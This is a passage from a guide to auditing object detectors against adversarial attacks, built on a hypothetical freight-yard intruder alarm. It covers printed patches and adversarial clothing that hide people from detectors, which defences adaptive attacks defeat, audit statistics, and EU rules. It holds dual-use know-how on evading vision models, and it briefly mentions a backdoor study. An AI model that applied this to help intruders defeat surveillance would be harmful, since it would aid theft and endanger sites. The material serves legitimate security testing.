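PBCAT lowered AP by 0.8 points on ordinary INRIA pictures, but against the adversarial clothes it roughly doubled the AP achieved by training on faint changes. Training a Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, 10 hours longer than training on faint changes. With LGS, the detector did worse against the patch than it did with no defence.

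The gains depend on the detector. For FCOS, a one-stage model, PBCAT raised AP against the patch by only 4.1 points, from 53.9% to 58.0%. Li and colleagues didn't test YOLO models, because the method starts from a backbone that has already had adversarial training, and none was available for YOLO. A yard with a YOLO detector would first have to pay for that training.

The evidence from real cameras consists of only four videos, supplied by other researchers, of clothes from two earlier attacks. PBCAT found the wearers in most frames. But those clothes were not designed to beat PBCAT, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment such clothes fooled the trained detector only 5.47% of the time. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests suffice because attacks usually weaken when printed. Attacks often do weaken, but the ranking of defences can also change. Jedi had the best AP of the nine defences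 in the digital test against the outfit optimised on three detectors, but came fifth with the real clothes.

### The unified evaluation of August 2025

Researchers had tested patch defences with different patches, positions and measures, so their results were hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, ran 11 defences under common conditions. They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, and pasted these onto INRIA and COCO pictures to produce 94,000 images. Two of the defences were certified ones, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard. The other nine ranked as follows against hiding attacks built on the undefended detectors:

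| Defence | Average AP for people | Lowest AP | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.83 s |
| AD-YOLO | 63.1% | 26.6% | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | 12 s |

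Without a defence, the average was 30.7%. The top three defences were almost level on average, but NutNet led by nearly nine points in the worst case. NutNet uses a generative model to spot regions that don't resemble ordinary pictures. It was only mediocre at outlining patches, and NAPGuard was the best, so an auditor should score the detector's final boxes rather than the masks.

Natural-looking patches evaded most of the defences, but they also did less harm to undefended detectors. One such attack left those detectors with an average AP of 73.5%, compared with 33.9% for an ordinary patch attack.

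#### Adaptive results

The ranking of the defences changed once the attacks took the defence into account. PAD remained effective, while SAC was easily defeated. NutNet was easier to attack than DIFFender, which had come last in the standard test. LGS failed when the researchers added smoothness to the attack's loss. The performance of Jedi and Zmask dropped less, apparently because a pattern that avoids the features they detect is also a weaker attack.

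Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to use, and DIFFender's to its randomness. An auditor should be wary of both explanations, because Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that unusable gradients and randomness had made many broken classifier defences look strong. Before crediting PAD with robustness, the auditor should at least replace its segmentation model with a simpler one that has usable gradients. Jedi's result may not extend to larger patterns, since the outfit optimised on three detectors beat it in 87.5% of frames.

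The certified defences scored lower than the best uncertified defence. Against a single patch from one attack on YOLOv3, AP was 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, 87.4% with NutNet and 32.2% with no defence. NutNet would be the better choice if that were the only attack. ObjectSeeker's guarantee also covers patches nobody has thought of yet, though only for the objects it can certify.

#### The physical test

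Zheng and colleagues printed 30 kinds of patch and took 540 frames of them with an iPhone 16 Pro at 3, 6 and 9 m, under five levels of light and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees. The patches did less damage at greater distances and in brighter light. The defences performed worst when the patch roughly faced the camera, within 30 degrees either way, which is how an intruder would naturally hold it. AP at those angles was 30 to 50 points lower than at others.

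Several defences that had worked on pasted patches also worked on printed ones. The exception was PAD, which still found and removed the patches but often mistook people for patches and removed them too. Many other defences overtook it. At the freight yard, a fault like that would hide intruders from the detector.

With 540 frames for 30 patches, each patch appears in 18 frames on average. That is too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle, so the test is better at revealing faults like PAD's than at measuring how often a defence fails.

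### Retesting after a repair

After the operator adds a defence or retrains the detector, the auditor records the new version and repeats the old attacks, including the ones that had failed, because the repair can introduce a new weakness. In Li and colleagues' tests, training FCOS on faint changes cut its AP against a patch from 53.9% to 29.9%.

If the old sheets no longer work, the detector may only have learned to recognise them. The auditor can guard against this by giving the operator some of the successful patterns for the repair and keeping others back for testing. Zheng and colleagues found that retraining can help one defence much more than another against an unfamiliar attack. They retrained three defences on their large collection and tested them on two attacks that it didn't include. Against one, SAC's AP rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, while AD-YOLO's rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

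The auditor next uses the four steps above to build new attacks against the repaired system. Suppose the old sheet got 13 of 36 approaches past the alarm before the repair and none after it, but a new sheet designed for the repaired system gets 9 past. The repair has stopped the old sheet, but most of the vulnerability remains.

The auditor also rechecks ordinary performance, at the yard's own threshold:

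- **People without sheets.** Testers walk up to the fence in plain clothes, high-visibility vests and busy prints, and carry boxes and boards. A masker that covers any of them has created a new way to miss people.
- **False alarms.** The auditor runs the old and new systems on the same recordings of the empty yard, from day and night.
- **Speed.** The auditor times the defence on the yard's own computer. At PAD's 30 seconds per picture, someone walking at 1.4 m per second covers 42 m between one result and the next, and could reach the fence before the detector has looked twice.

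If the system fails again, the operator will want another repair and retest. The operator learns more about the auditor's patterns in each round, so the counted approaches at the end need a sheet that was not used in any repair.

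## Reading the numbers in an audit report

If someone carries a printed sheet up to the freight yard's fence and no alarm sounds, the system has a weakness, even if the alarm sounds in every later test. If the alarm does sound, the auditor has learned only that this sheet failed on this occasion. A better sheet, or the same one in different light, might have worked.

Every robustness figure that comes from attacks is an upper limit on the model's true robustness. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains this for image classifiers. A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly under every alteration within the attacker's budget. Nobody can try every alteration, so testers run an attack and count the pictures the classifier still labels correctly. A stronger attack finds more errors and brings the figure closer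 to the true one. Likewise, if a detector still finds 80% of the people in a set of pictures under attack, its worst-case result on those pictures is 80% or lower.

Random trials are even less informative. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of including a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately. Years of trouble-free operation are therefore weak evidence of how the yard's detector would cope with an attack.

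Only a proof can set a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) explains that the worst case lies between the certified figure and the measured one. For example, Xiang and colleagues certified 18.0% of PASCAL VOC objects against a patch placed over them. If the detector still found 60% of all the objects under the best available attack, by the same criterion, the worst case would be between 18% and 60%. A measured figure below the certified one would mean a mistake in the proof, the code or the test. Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs usually cover only the pictures tested.

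### One test, five headlines

Suppose the freight-yard auditor stages 40 approaches, ten with each of four adversarial sheets, and saves 100 frames from each approach, ten in every distance band. These invented results could produce any of the following headlines:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Frames in which the detector missed the person | 2,800 of 4,000 (70%) |
| Increase over the same walks without a sheet | 50 points, from 20% to 70% |
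| Distance bands crossed without a single detection | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Approaches without an alarm, all sheets | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Approaches without an alarm, most effective sheet | 6 of 10 (60%) |

All five figures are correct. The yard's claim is about whole approaches with the most effective sheet, so the last row is the most relevant. But ten runs is a small sample, and the auditor used those same runs to pick out that sheet as the most effective.

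Wang and colleagues calculate that, for cars that store traffic signs in memory, simply choosing whether to count success by frame or by whole approach to a sign can shift the attack success rate by about 50 percentage points.

### Misses that the attack did not cause

Papers also disagree about objects that the detector misses anyway. Suppose the auditor pastes a pattern into 100 stored pictures of a person. Without the pattern, the detector finds the person in 80 of them. With it, the detector finds the person in 40 of those 80 and in none of the other 20. The attack's success rate could be:

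- 60%, if the auditor counts every picture in which the detector misses the person.
- 50%, if the auditor counts only the 80 pictures in which the detector found the person to begin with. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark of patches on traffic signs, defines success this way.
- 40%, if the auditor counts only the new misses but divides them by all 100 pictures, as *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) does for misread traffic signs.

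The first method wrongly attributes 20 misses to the pattern. With the third, even a perfect attack couldn't score above 80%. The second method best measures what the pattern adds, though all the misses count towards the yard's verdict.

The way success rates are calculated can change even within a single paper. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides by the total number of frames for hiding and appearing attacks, but only by the number of frames with a correct detection for mislabelling attacks, so its success rates for hiding and mislabelling can't be directly compared.

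*DARTS* (2018) reports success rates above 90% for attacks that make a detector misread signs filmed from a passing car. These rates count only the frames in which the detector found a sign. If a detector found a sign in only 10 of 100 frames and misread it in 9 of those, the success rate would still be 90%.

The effect is large in real data too. In one of *REAP*'s two test sets, Faster R-CNN missed 20.2% of signs without a patch and 50.5% with a small patch. The increase is 30.3 percentage points, and the attack success rate by *REAP*'s own definition is 39.2%.

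### A drop in mAP and the share of people hidden

An attack can cause a large drop in mAP even when the detector still reports every person. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. The patch may break one box into several overlapping pieces, or it may shrink the box until it covers only the upper body. In either case the intersection over union (IoU) can fall below 0.5, so the person counts as a miss and the reported boxes count as false detections. A car would probably still brake for the smaller box, and the yard's alarm would still sound.

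A stricter proposed measure counts a person as hidden by a patch only if no predicted box touches that person. The table compares two patches tested on the YOLOv3 detector. As in the TriPatch study, the mAP without a patch is 100% by definition.

| Patch | mAP under attack | People without a correct box | Pictures with at least one fully hidden person |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA, built on YOLOv4 | 28.3% | 52.5% | 36.0% |
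| P³A, built on SSD | 29.8% | 68.1% | 69.9% |

The first patch is slightly more effective than the second by mAP, but the second is nearly twice as effective by the metric in the last column.

The last column counts pictures, while the one before it counts people, so it isn't simply a stricter version of the same measure. If a picture shows three people and the patch hides each of them independently 20% of the time, at least one person disappears in 49% of such pictures. A hidden person in a crowd can also go uncounted in the last column, because a neighbour's box that touches them counts as a detection.

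The same picture can score differently under other measures. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study that counts a picture as a success only if the attack removes every box. If a patch hides one of three people, the attack fails by that study's measure, succeeds by Cao and colleagues' measure, and scores 33% when counted per person. Nguyen and colleagues also list the "image-level blind degree", the share of pictures in which the detector still finds something, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

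*BadDet+* (2026), a study of planted triggers, found an even larger gap. An earlier backdoor attack cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 3.75% but succeeded in only 44.35% of cases, and it cut FCOS's mAP to 4.89% but succeeded in only 28.65%.

A buyer may also prefer a different detector depending on the measure. Under *REAP*'s largest patches, DINO had a higher mAP than Faster R-CNN (39.5% against 18.2%) but missed more of the signs (62.8% against 50.0%). *REAP* reports mAP as well because the share of missed signs depends on the confidence threshold. That dependence is an advantage in an audit, since the yard uses a single threshold.

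### The average attack, the worst attack and ISO/IEC 30107-3

Testers of face and fingerprint systems have a similar problem, because someone may try to fool the sensor with a mask or an artificial finger. The international standard for such tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3. ISO's catalogue lists the second edition, from January 2023, as the published version.

The standard groups fakes into "species" by production method. For each species, the laboratory reports the share of attempts in which the system accepts the fake as genuine. It also reports the rate for the most successful species at a given level of attacker skill and resources. Separately, it reports how often the system mistakes genuine users for attackers.

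ISO (2023) gives an example of why the average detection rate isn't enough. In a test with ten species of fake, one system detects 90% of the attempts, catching every attempt with nine of the species and none with the tenth. Another system detects 85% of the attempts with each species. The first system is less secure because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get past it whenever they like, unless something else prevents attackers from using that species.

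The freight-yard auditor can use this format. A species could be all the sheets the auditor built with one method on one surrogate model and printed on one material. The report would give the results for each species, then the worst result among them, and list false alarms on a separate line.

The standard covers only biometric sensors and excludes the security of the system as a whole, so following it would not certify an alarm. According to the standard, a rate above zero proves that a fake can work, but a more practised tester might succeed more often. It also warns that rates for one set of fakes may not apply to another, and that a second laboratory may not get the same results.

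### How many runs are enough

Even with a single sheet and a clear definition of success, a small number of runs leaves a lot of room for luck. A one-sided 95% upper limit shows how high the true rate could plausibly be. If n independent runs produce no successes, the limit is the rate p at which such a result would still happen one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The tests on commercial cars ran each combination three times, which puts the limit at 63%. An attack that works on more than half of all drives could easily fail three times in a row. Three successes in three runs prove that the attack can work, but they show only that its true rate exceeds about 37%, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05.

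The limit falls to 26% after ten failed attacks, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300. For about 20 or more failed attacks, it is approximately 3 divided by the number of attacks.

The yard's acceptance criterion requires 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of approaches pass without an alarm. The auditor can choose among several tests that meet it:

| Silent approaches allowed | Approaches needed | Chance of passing if the true silent rate is 2% |
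|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 88% |
| 3 | 76 | 93% |

The shortest test often fails good systems. If the true rate of silent approaches is only 2%, the system still has a 44% chance of failing, because one silent run is enough to fail it. At 36 approaches a day, the longest test in the table takes just over two days, which is probably worth the extra time.

The auditor has to choose the test in advance. If the operator may add 17 approaches, for a total of 46, whenever one of the planned 29 is silent, a system with a true silent rate of 10% will pass about 7% of the time instead of at most 5%. If the operator may instead repeat the whole 29-approach test five times and publish the best result, the same system has a 21% chance of passing at least once.

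Failing the test doesn't necessarily show that a system's true rate exceeds 10%. In a test of 46 approaches, the auditor would need at least nine silent ones to show that with 95% confidence. Two to eight silent approaches are inconclusive, and the auditor should say so in the report.

Readers should also check whether a report gives a one-sided or two-sided limit. Many statistics programs print two-sided 95% intervals by default. If none of 29 approaches is silent, the two-sided interval extends to about 12%, while the one-sided limit is 9.8%. The same data could therefore seem to fail the criterion in one report and pass it in another.

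### Frames from the same walk

These calculations assume independent runs, and neighbouring video frames aren't independent. A standard correction for N frames in groups of m, where ρ is the correlation between frames of the same walk, gives the effective number of independent frames:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

For 1,000 frames from ten walks with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of frames is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20. Filming at a higher frame rate doesn't help, because the effective number can't exceed 20 with ten walks and this correlation.

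If the detector missed the person in 30% of the 1,000 frames, treating the frames as independent would give an upper limit of about 32%. With 20 effective frames, the limit is roughly 47%. A reader who sees a narrow interval around a per-frame rate should check the number of walks. In the test of adversarial clothes, for instance, only two people were filmed turning in a circle, so more frames of them would provide little information about other people.

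Whole approaches can be related too. If all 46 happen on one sunny afternoon, they will be more alike than approaches made in different weeks. According to ISO's standard, the uncertainty for each kind of fake depends on how many copies the laboratory tested and how many people took part. The freight-yard auditor should therefore spread the counted approaches over several days, carriers and printed copies of the chosen sheet. If one carrier or one copy accounts for most of the silent approaches, the formula for independent runs no longer applies.

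### The most effective sheet looks better than it is

The most effective of the four sheets in the first table got 6 of 10 approaches past the alarm. Part of that result is probably luck, as with any sheet picked from preliminary runs. If all four sheets really worked 20% of the time, the best of them would still average about 33% over ten runs. The chance of it reaching 6 or more would be only about 2.5%, so this sheet probably is better than the others. But 60% is probably too high, and the calculated limits would also be wrong, because the formulas assume that the auditor chose the sheet before seeing the results. New runs with the chosen sheet remove this bias.

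The same bias can arise when the auditor designs a pattern, because it will usually do better on the pictures it was optimised on than on others. *REAP* avoids this by optimising each patch on a few pictures (five per class of sign in its main test) and evaluating it on the rest.

New runs give a fair estimate of how effective the auditor's sheet is, but an attacker may have a better one.

Some auditors try to account for other attacks by averaging the success rates of many methods and adding a confidence interval. Suppose an auditor tries ten methods, and two succeed in 60% of pictures and eight in 5%. The average is 16%, and the usual formula gives an upper 95% limit of about 29%. But an attacker who uses one of the two strong methods still succeeds in 60% of pictures.

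The formula assumes that the auditor drew the ten methods at random from some population of attacks. But auditors pick known methods with working code, and attackers pick the ones that succeed. Adding ten more weak methods would lower the average to 10.5% without making the detector any safer. A confidence interval can reasonably describe future approaches with one particular sheet in similar conditions, but not what attackers in general will do.

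### What the report must contain

Robustness results are hard to compare, as Owotogbe and colleagues also point out, but enough detail in the report helps. It should include at least the following:

| Contents | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The claim, threat model and acceptance criterion, with the date of the agreement | Check that nobody moved the pass mark afterwards |
| Checksums of the installed weights and software, the threshold, camera settings and alarm rule | Tell whether the result applies to the system now in use |
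| The definitions of an attempt and a success, including the treatment of objects missed without an attack | Compare the rate with other results |
| Every attack tried, including those that failed, with its surrogate models, budget, steps, random starts and queries | Judge how thoroughly the auditor searched |
| Raw counts for each sheet, carrier, lighting condition and control | Recalculate the rates |
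| The preliminary runs, the choice of the final sheet and the reason for each discarded run | Look for selection bias |
| The method for the confidence limits and the unit it treats as independent | Repeat the statistics |
| Missed people and false alarms without an attack | See how the system performs on an ordinary day |

Raw results also help readers find mistakes. *REAP*'s conclusion says that clearly visible patches succeed on less than 28% of signs against an undefended detector. Its detailed results for the smallest patch show success rates of 28.0%, 38.9% and 39.2% against the three undefended detectors, so someone who read only the conclusion would underestimate the attack.

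An auditor may have good reasons to discard a run, such as the carrier letting go of the sheet or the camera losing power. But if the auditor decides this after hearing whether the alarm sounded, the exclusions can change the verdict. In a 46-run test where the alarm stayed silent twice, discarding one of those runs and replacing it with a successful detection turns a failure into a pass. The test plan should therefore include the rules for discarding a run, and someone who doesn't know the run's result should apply them.

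### What the auditor may withhold

Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to publish their code and trained models, because even careful evaluations can contain subtle errors that others may find. A public audit report on a working alarm can't disclose as much. It may leave out the successful patterns, the code that produced them, the fine-tuned weights and the exact spots where the detector performs worst. An independent reviewer should be able to examine all of this under a confidentiality agreement and rerun some of the tests.

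The public report can still include a checksum of each withheld file. The checksum is useless to an attacker, but a reviewer could use it years later to confirm that a pattern in the auditor's archive is the one from the test.

Wang and colleagues did not name the four cars they tested, so owners can't find out whether theirs is the one that missed stop signs, and other researchers can't check whether the manufacturer has since fixed the problem.

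Auditors should always publish the number of runs, the failures, the exclusions and the limits of the claim, since readers can't judge the result without them and an intruder gains little from them. They should also describe the general design of a defence, because the adaptive attacks were already built on the assumption that an intruder knows it.

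## Using the findings in a deployment decision

The freight-yard operator can learn from the audit report whether the tests support the claim. The operator should then decide separately whether to rely on the camera, because the operator bears the loss if someone gets in. The auditor can explain the findings but shouldn't decide which risks the operator accepts.

### Weighing a finding

An attack's success rate alone isn't enough to judge how urgent a weakness is. The operator also needs to know how much harm a successful attack would do, who would want to try it, what effort and access it takes, whether anyone would notice, and what else would catch the failure. The table applies these questions to four invented findings from the yard.

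| Finding | Harm | Who might try | Effort and access | Chance of noticing | What else might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sheet built on the public weights silences some approaches | Theft | Organised thieves | Weeks of skilled work and a printer | Low | A guard on patrol |
| A sheet built on the fine-tuned weights silences more | Theft | Thieves with inside help | The same, plus a copy of the weights | Low | A guard on patrol |
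| A poster causes false alarms | Guards may switch off the alarm | Thieves or vandals | Skilled work, a printer and some rehearsal | High | Guards who look for the cause |
| Any employee's account can overwrite the weights file | The camera may miss everyone | A dishonest employee | A few minutes at a desk | Low | A daily check of the file's checksum |

The overwritable weights file is the most urgent finding, although the sheets took most of the auditor's time. An employee could exploit it without any knowledge of machine learning, and the repair is cheap. The yard's claim excludes tampered weights, so this finding can't change the verdict, but the operator should fix the problem before relying on the camera.

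Attacks that are harder to notice can be used for longer. Guards would probably find the poster after a night or two. A silent approach leaves no alarm record, so thieves could reuse a sheet until someone notices that goods are missing and checks the video.

Some operators will want to estimate their losses in money. Suppose a theft costs €50,000, the operator expects one attempt with a sheet every two years, and 10% of attempts succeed. The average loss is €2,500 a year, which might not justify a new sensor. But if a gang learns that the sheet sometimes works and tries every month, the average loss rises to €60,000 a year. The audit measures only the success rate, so the operator has to guess the number of attempts, which can change as soon as attackers hear about the weakness.

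Averages are even less useful when a single failure could kill someone. A carmaker should first determine whether the brakes depend on this detector alone, then consider how often someone is likely to attack it.

### How much a white-box success should count

Suppose the auditor also stages 46 approaches with a sheet built using the fine-tuned weights, and 14 of them (30%) raise no alarm. The yard's claim assumes an outsider who doesn't have those weights. The operator might see the 30% as irrelevant, or as an estimate of how often such a sheet will prevent an alarm once the weights leak.

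There are good reasons to discount a successful white-box attack. When researchers transferred printed attacks to four commercial cars without access to the cars' models, 28 of 30 combinations failed every time. An insider who can copy the weights can probably also leave a gate open, which is easier than designing a pattern. White-box success also does little to distinguish good detectors from bad ones. A determined tester with the weights can defeat almost any undefended detector, so an operator who rejected every system that failed this way would have few left to choose from.

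These reasons are weaker when the detector derives from public weights, as the yard's does. An outsider can photograph the ground in front of the fence, fine-tune the public weights on those pictures and design an attack against the resulting model. This surrogate should be closer to the installed model than the public weights are, and the auditor can build one too. If a sheet designed against the surrogate suppresses detection in 25% of approaches, compared with 30% for the white-box sheet, keeping the fine-tuned weights secret does very little to protect the yard.

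Weights can also leak. If the chance of a leak is 5% a year, the chance of at least one leak over eight years of service is about 34%. The operator may never find out, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Attackers will also be able to try any new transfer methods published during those eight years.

A successful white-box attack should therefore count as a warning when a company trained the detector from scratch on private data, stores it in protected hardware and replaces it often. At the freight yard, such an attack should count as close to the real threat. It can't change a pass to a fail, because the claim the parties agreed on concerns an outsider. But it can justify tighter conditions, such as a second sensor, better protection of the weights or an earlier repeat of the audit.

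### The possible decisions

The operator can deploy the system, deploy it with conditions, have it repaired and retested, or refuse it. The right choice depends partly on what the system would replace. A camera that misses some well-prepared intruders may still improve security at a fence that nobody watches, but it could make a guarded site less safe if the operator dismisses the guards because of it.

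Deploying without conditions makes sense when the system has met its criterion and the remaining risks are small. Someone with the authority to accept those risks should sign a list of them, including the attacks outside the audit's scope.

Conditions on deployment have to address the failure that the auditor found. A guard who reviews every alarm can dismiss false ones, but won't catch an intruder concealed by a hiding attack, because there is no alarm to review. The guard would have to watch the live picture or patrol the fence. A second sensor helps against hiding attacks if either sensor can trigger the alarm. Restricting the system's use helps if the dangerous circumstances, such as darkness, are easy to recognise and another safeguard covers them.

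Repairing the detector is the natural choice when the auditor knows why it failed and the operator can wait. The existing guards stay on duty in the meantime, and the retest needs new attacks designed for the repaired system.

Refusing deployment is right when a single failure could do severe harm, nothing else would catch it, and no repair has worked. It can also be right for a low-risk system if meeting the conditions for deployment would cost more than the system saves.

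### The result at the freight yard

The auditor stages the 46 counted approaches with the sheet chosen in the preliminary runs, and the alarm stays silent on four. The system has not met the criterion, because the agreed plan allowed only one silent approach in 46. The observed rate of 8.7% is below the 10% limit, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is about 19%.

Four silent approaches are still inconclusive, because a system whose true rate of silent approaches is exactly 10% would produce four or fewer about half the time. The data are consistent with true rates from roughly 3% to 19%.

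The operator could order a longer test, planned in advance, to try to narrow the range. If the true rate is 8.7%, the test would need more than 3,000 approaches for the system to have an 80% chance of passing. At 36 approaches a day, that would take about three months.

| Option | Effect on an intruder with the sheet | Main drawback | Tests still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the camera as it is | Up to about 19% may get past the alarm | The risk may exceed the agreed limit | None |
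| Rely on it only in high sun | Perhaps fewer get past | Other hours need another safeguard | New approaches in high sun |
| Add a thermal sensor | Probably far fewer get past | Cost and extra false alarms | New approaches with both sensors |
| Add patrols at irregular times | Some silent intruders meet a guard | Wages | A trial of the patrols |
| Repair the detector | Unknown until the retest | Delay and possible new weaknesses | New attacks and new approaches |
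| Refuse the system | The guards remain responsible | No benefit from the camera | None |

Even if most of the silent approaches happened in low sun, the results may not support a claim restricted to high sun. Suppose the camera failed on three of 15 approaches in low sun and on one of 31 in the other conditions. The upper limit on the failure rate for those 31 is still about 14%, so the data don't support the narrower claim either. The true limit could be higher, because the operator chose the restriction after seeing where the failures were.

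The thermal sensor is more promising. If it misses 10% of people carrying the sheet, independently of the camera, and either sensor can trigger the alarm, the silent rate falls from 8.7% to about 0.9%. Such a system would pass a new test of 46 approaches about 94% of the time. The two sensors' misses may be related, but because either sensor can trigger the alarm, the combined silent rate can't exceed the thermal sensor's own miss rate. A thermal sensor that missed only 5% of these intruders would therefore keep the combined rate at or below 5%.

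Patrols help only if intruders can't predict them. An intruder who needs ten minutes at the fence has a one-in-three chance of meeting a guard who passes at a random moment in each half hour. If the guard always comes on the hour and the half hour, the intruder can start just after the guard has gone.

The best choice for this yard is probably to keep the guards, add the thermal sensor and test the combined installation. The camera can run as an extra aid in the meantime, because it still sounded the alarm on 42 of 46 approaches by a well-prepared intruder. The operator shouldn't tell an insurer or a customer that the system passed. Retraining the detector could follow, but it takes longer, and the sheet built on the fine-tuned weights suggests a determined attacker would find another pattern.

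### Advai's tests of a security-industry detector

Published accounts of commercial audits rarely include enough detail to follow a decision like this one. *Advai*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes how the testing company Advai assessed an object detector for the security industry. Advai altered images with naturally occurring changes such as camera noise, different lighting and rotation. It also made adversarial changes to trusted images to find the small alterations that did the most damage.

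Advai's advice includes using synthetic training data. If a detector performs badly in fog because its training images come from sunny California, the developer can add artificial fog to some of them. Advai applies its tools to the data first, then to the model before and after deployment.

The account gives no measured results. Readers can't tell which detector Advai tested, how often the attacks succeeded, what the client changed or whether the changes worked. It also doesn't mention printed patches, so it provides no evidence about attacks in which someone carries one up to a fence.

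Advai is also describing its own product. It says the approach serves to "immunise" the system against sophisticated threats, but admits in its list of shortcomings that the tests don't cover every attack. It also recommends adversarial tests as a reliable way to assess robustness to natural changes, although the two kinds of robustness need separate evidence. The other shortcomings are useful for planning. More resilience may reduce accuracy, the recommended changes may need more computing power, and a new model or new data requires a new assessment.

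### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must take measures suited to the system's risks and context against poisoned data, poisoned models and adversarial examples. In the instructions for use, they must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

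Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for adversarial robustness. Its second paragraph leaves the measurement of appropriate levels to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte finds shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between their legal terms and those of machine-learning research. The penalties are more precise. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

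These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. The regulation cites delays in producing standards and appointing national authorities.

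Many object detectors will fall outside Article 15. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, lists biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the uses in Annex III. The freight-yard camera detects people without identifying them, so it is probably not high-risk unless the yard counts as critical infrastructure. If it were high-risk, the operator might have a provider's duties as well as a user's, because the operator fine-tuned the model and put the system into service.

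The duties will cover a high-risk system that was in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An operator with an old, vulnerable detector might therefore put off replacing the model if that could count as a significant change and bring in the full set of duties.

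### The supporting European standards

Standards are supposed to define "appropriate level" in terms a provider can check. The most relevant one for adversarial attacks is EN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which is still a draft from Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. It covers data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial attacks, and has clauses on when to test during a system's life, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge and which acceptance criteria to use.

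It promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. Its introduction says the required security depends on the system's purpose and circumstances, and that the measures give no guarantee against all possible attacks. A single pass mark for all detectors therefore seems unlikely, and the operator and auditor will probably still have to justify a figure such as the yard's 10%.

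An auditor testing patches would do better to use the draft's term "model evasion" than "adversarial example". The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", but a printed patch can change every pixel it covers by any amount. The definition of "model evasion" is broader and should cover patches.

Germany's public enquiry on the draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry by DIN, the German standards institute. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up the AI standards by skipping the final vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, so the first published standard may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

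A different standard covers robustness to ordinary changes, and it is further from completion. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives January 2027 as the date of a draft titled "Accuracy and robustness", though the abstract beside it describes transparency. A separate project on accuracy began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN. An operator who must decide this year can use the clause headings of EN 18282 as a checklist, but can't claim to meet a European standard.

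### Rules for vehicles and machines

*Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023), a presentation by the German security agency BSI, describes the main cybersecurity rules for vehicles as largely lacking AI-specific features. UN Regulation 155 requires a cybersecurity management system and concentrates on how a manufacturer organises its work. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 classifies cybersecurity activities. A manufacturer could therefore have a well-run security department and still sell a car that fails to detect stop signs with adversarial patches on them.

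The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles has sections on cybersecurity and software updates. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues from a French research project that ended in 2024, says that none of the regulation's requirements refers to an AI component. These descriptions are two to three years old, so a manufacturer should check for later amendments. They include no numerical threshold for adversarial robustness, and the 90% figure in the German traffic-sign trial was only an illustration.

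Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that vehicle law lets authorities retest cars already in production against the newer, broader requirements. The AI Act's wording alone doesn't give them this power. In principle, a regulator could buy a car and test it with printed signs, but it would still need to decide how many failures to accept.

The European Union has taken machinery, including robots, out of the group of products that must follow the AI Act's high-risk rules directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A company that buys a warehouse robot before then should put its own robustness criterion in the purchase contract.

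### How long a result stays valid

The freight-yard result applies to one installation on the days of the test. Owotogbe and colleagues note that robustness evidence can go out of date when the data, the model or the conditions of use change. The operator can often begin with a smaller check, since not every change calls for a complete new audit.

| Change | First check | When to stage new approaches |
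|---|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | Repeat the digital attacks and build new ones | Always |
| New camera, lens or exposure settings | Measure the printed colours again and correct the patterns | Always |
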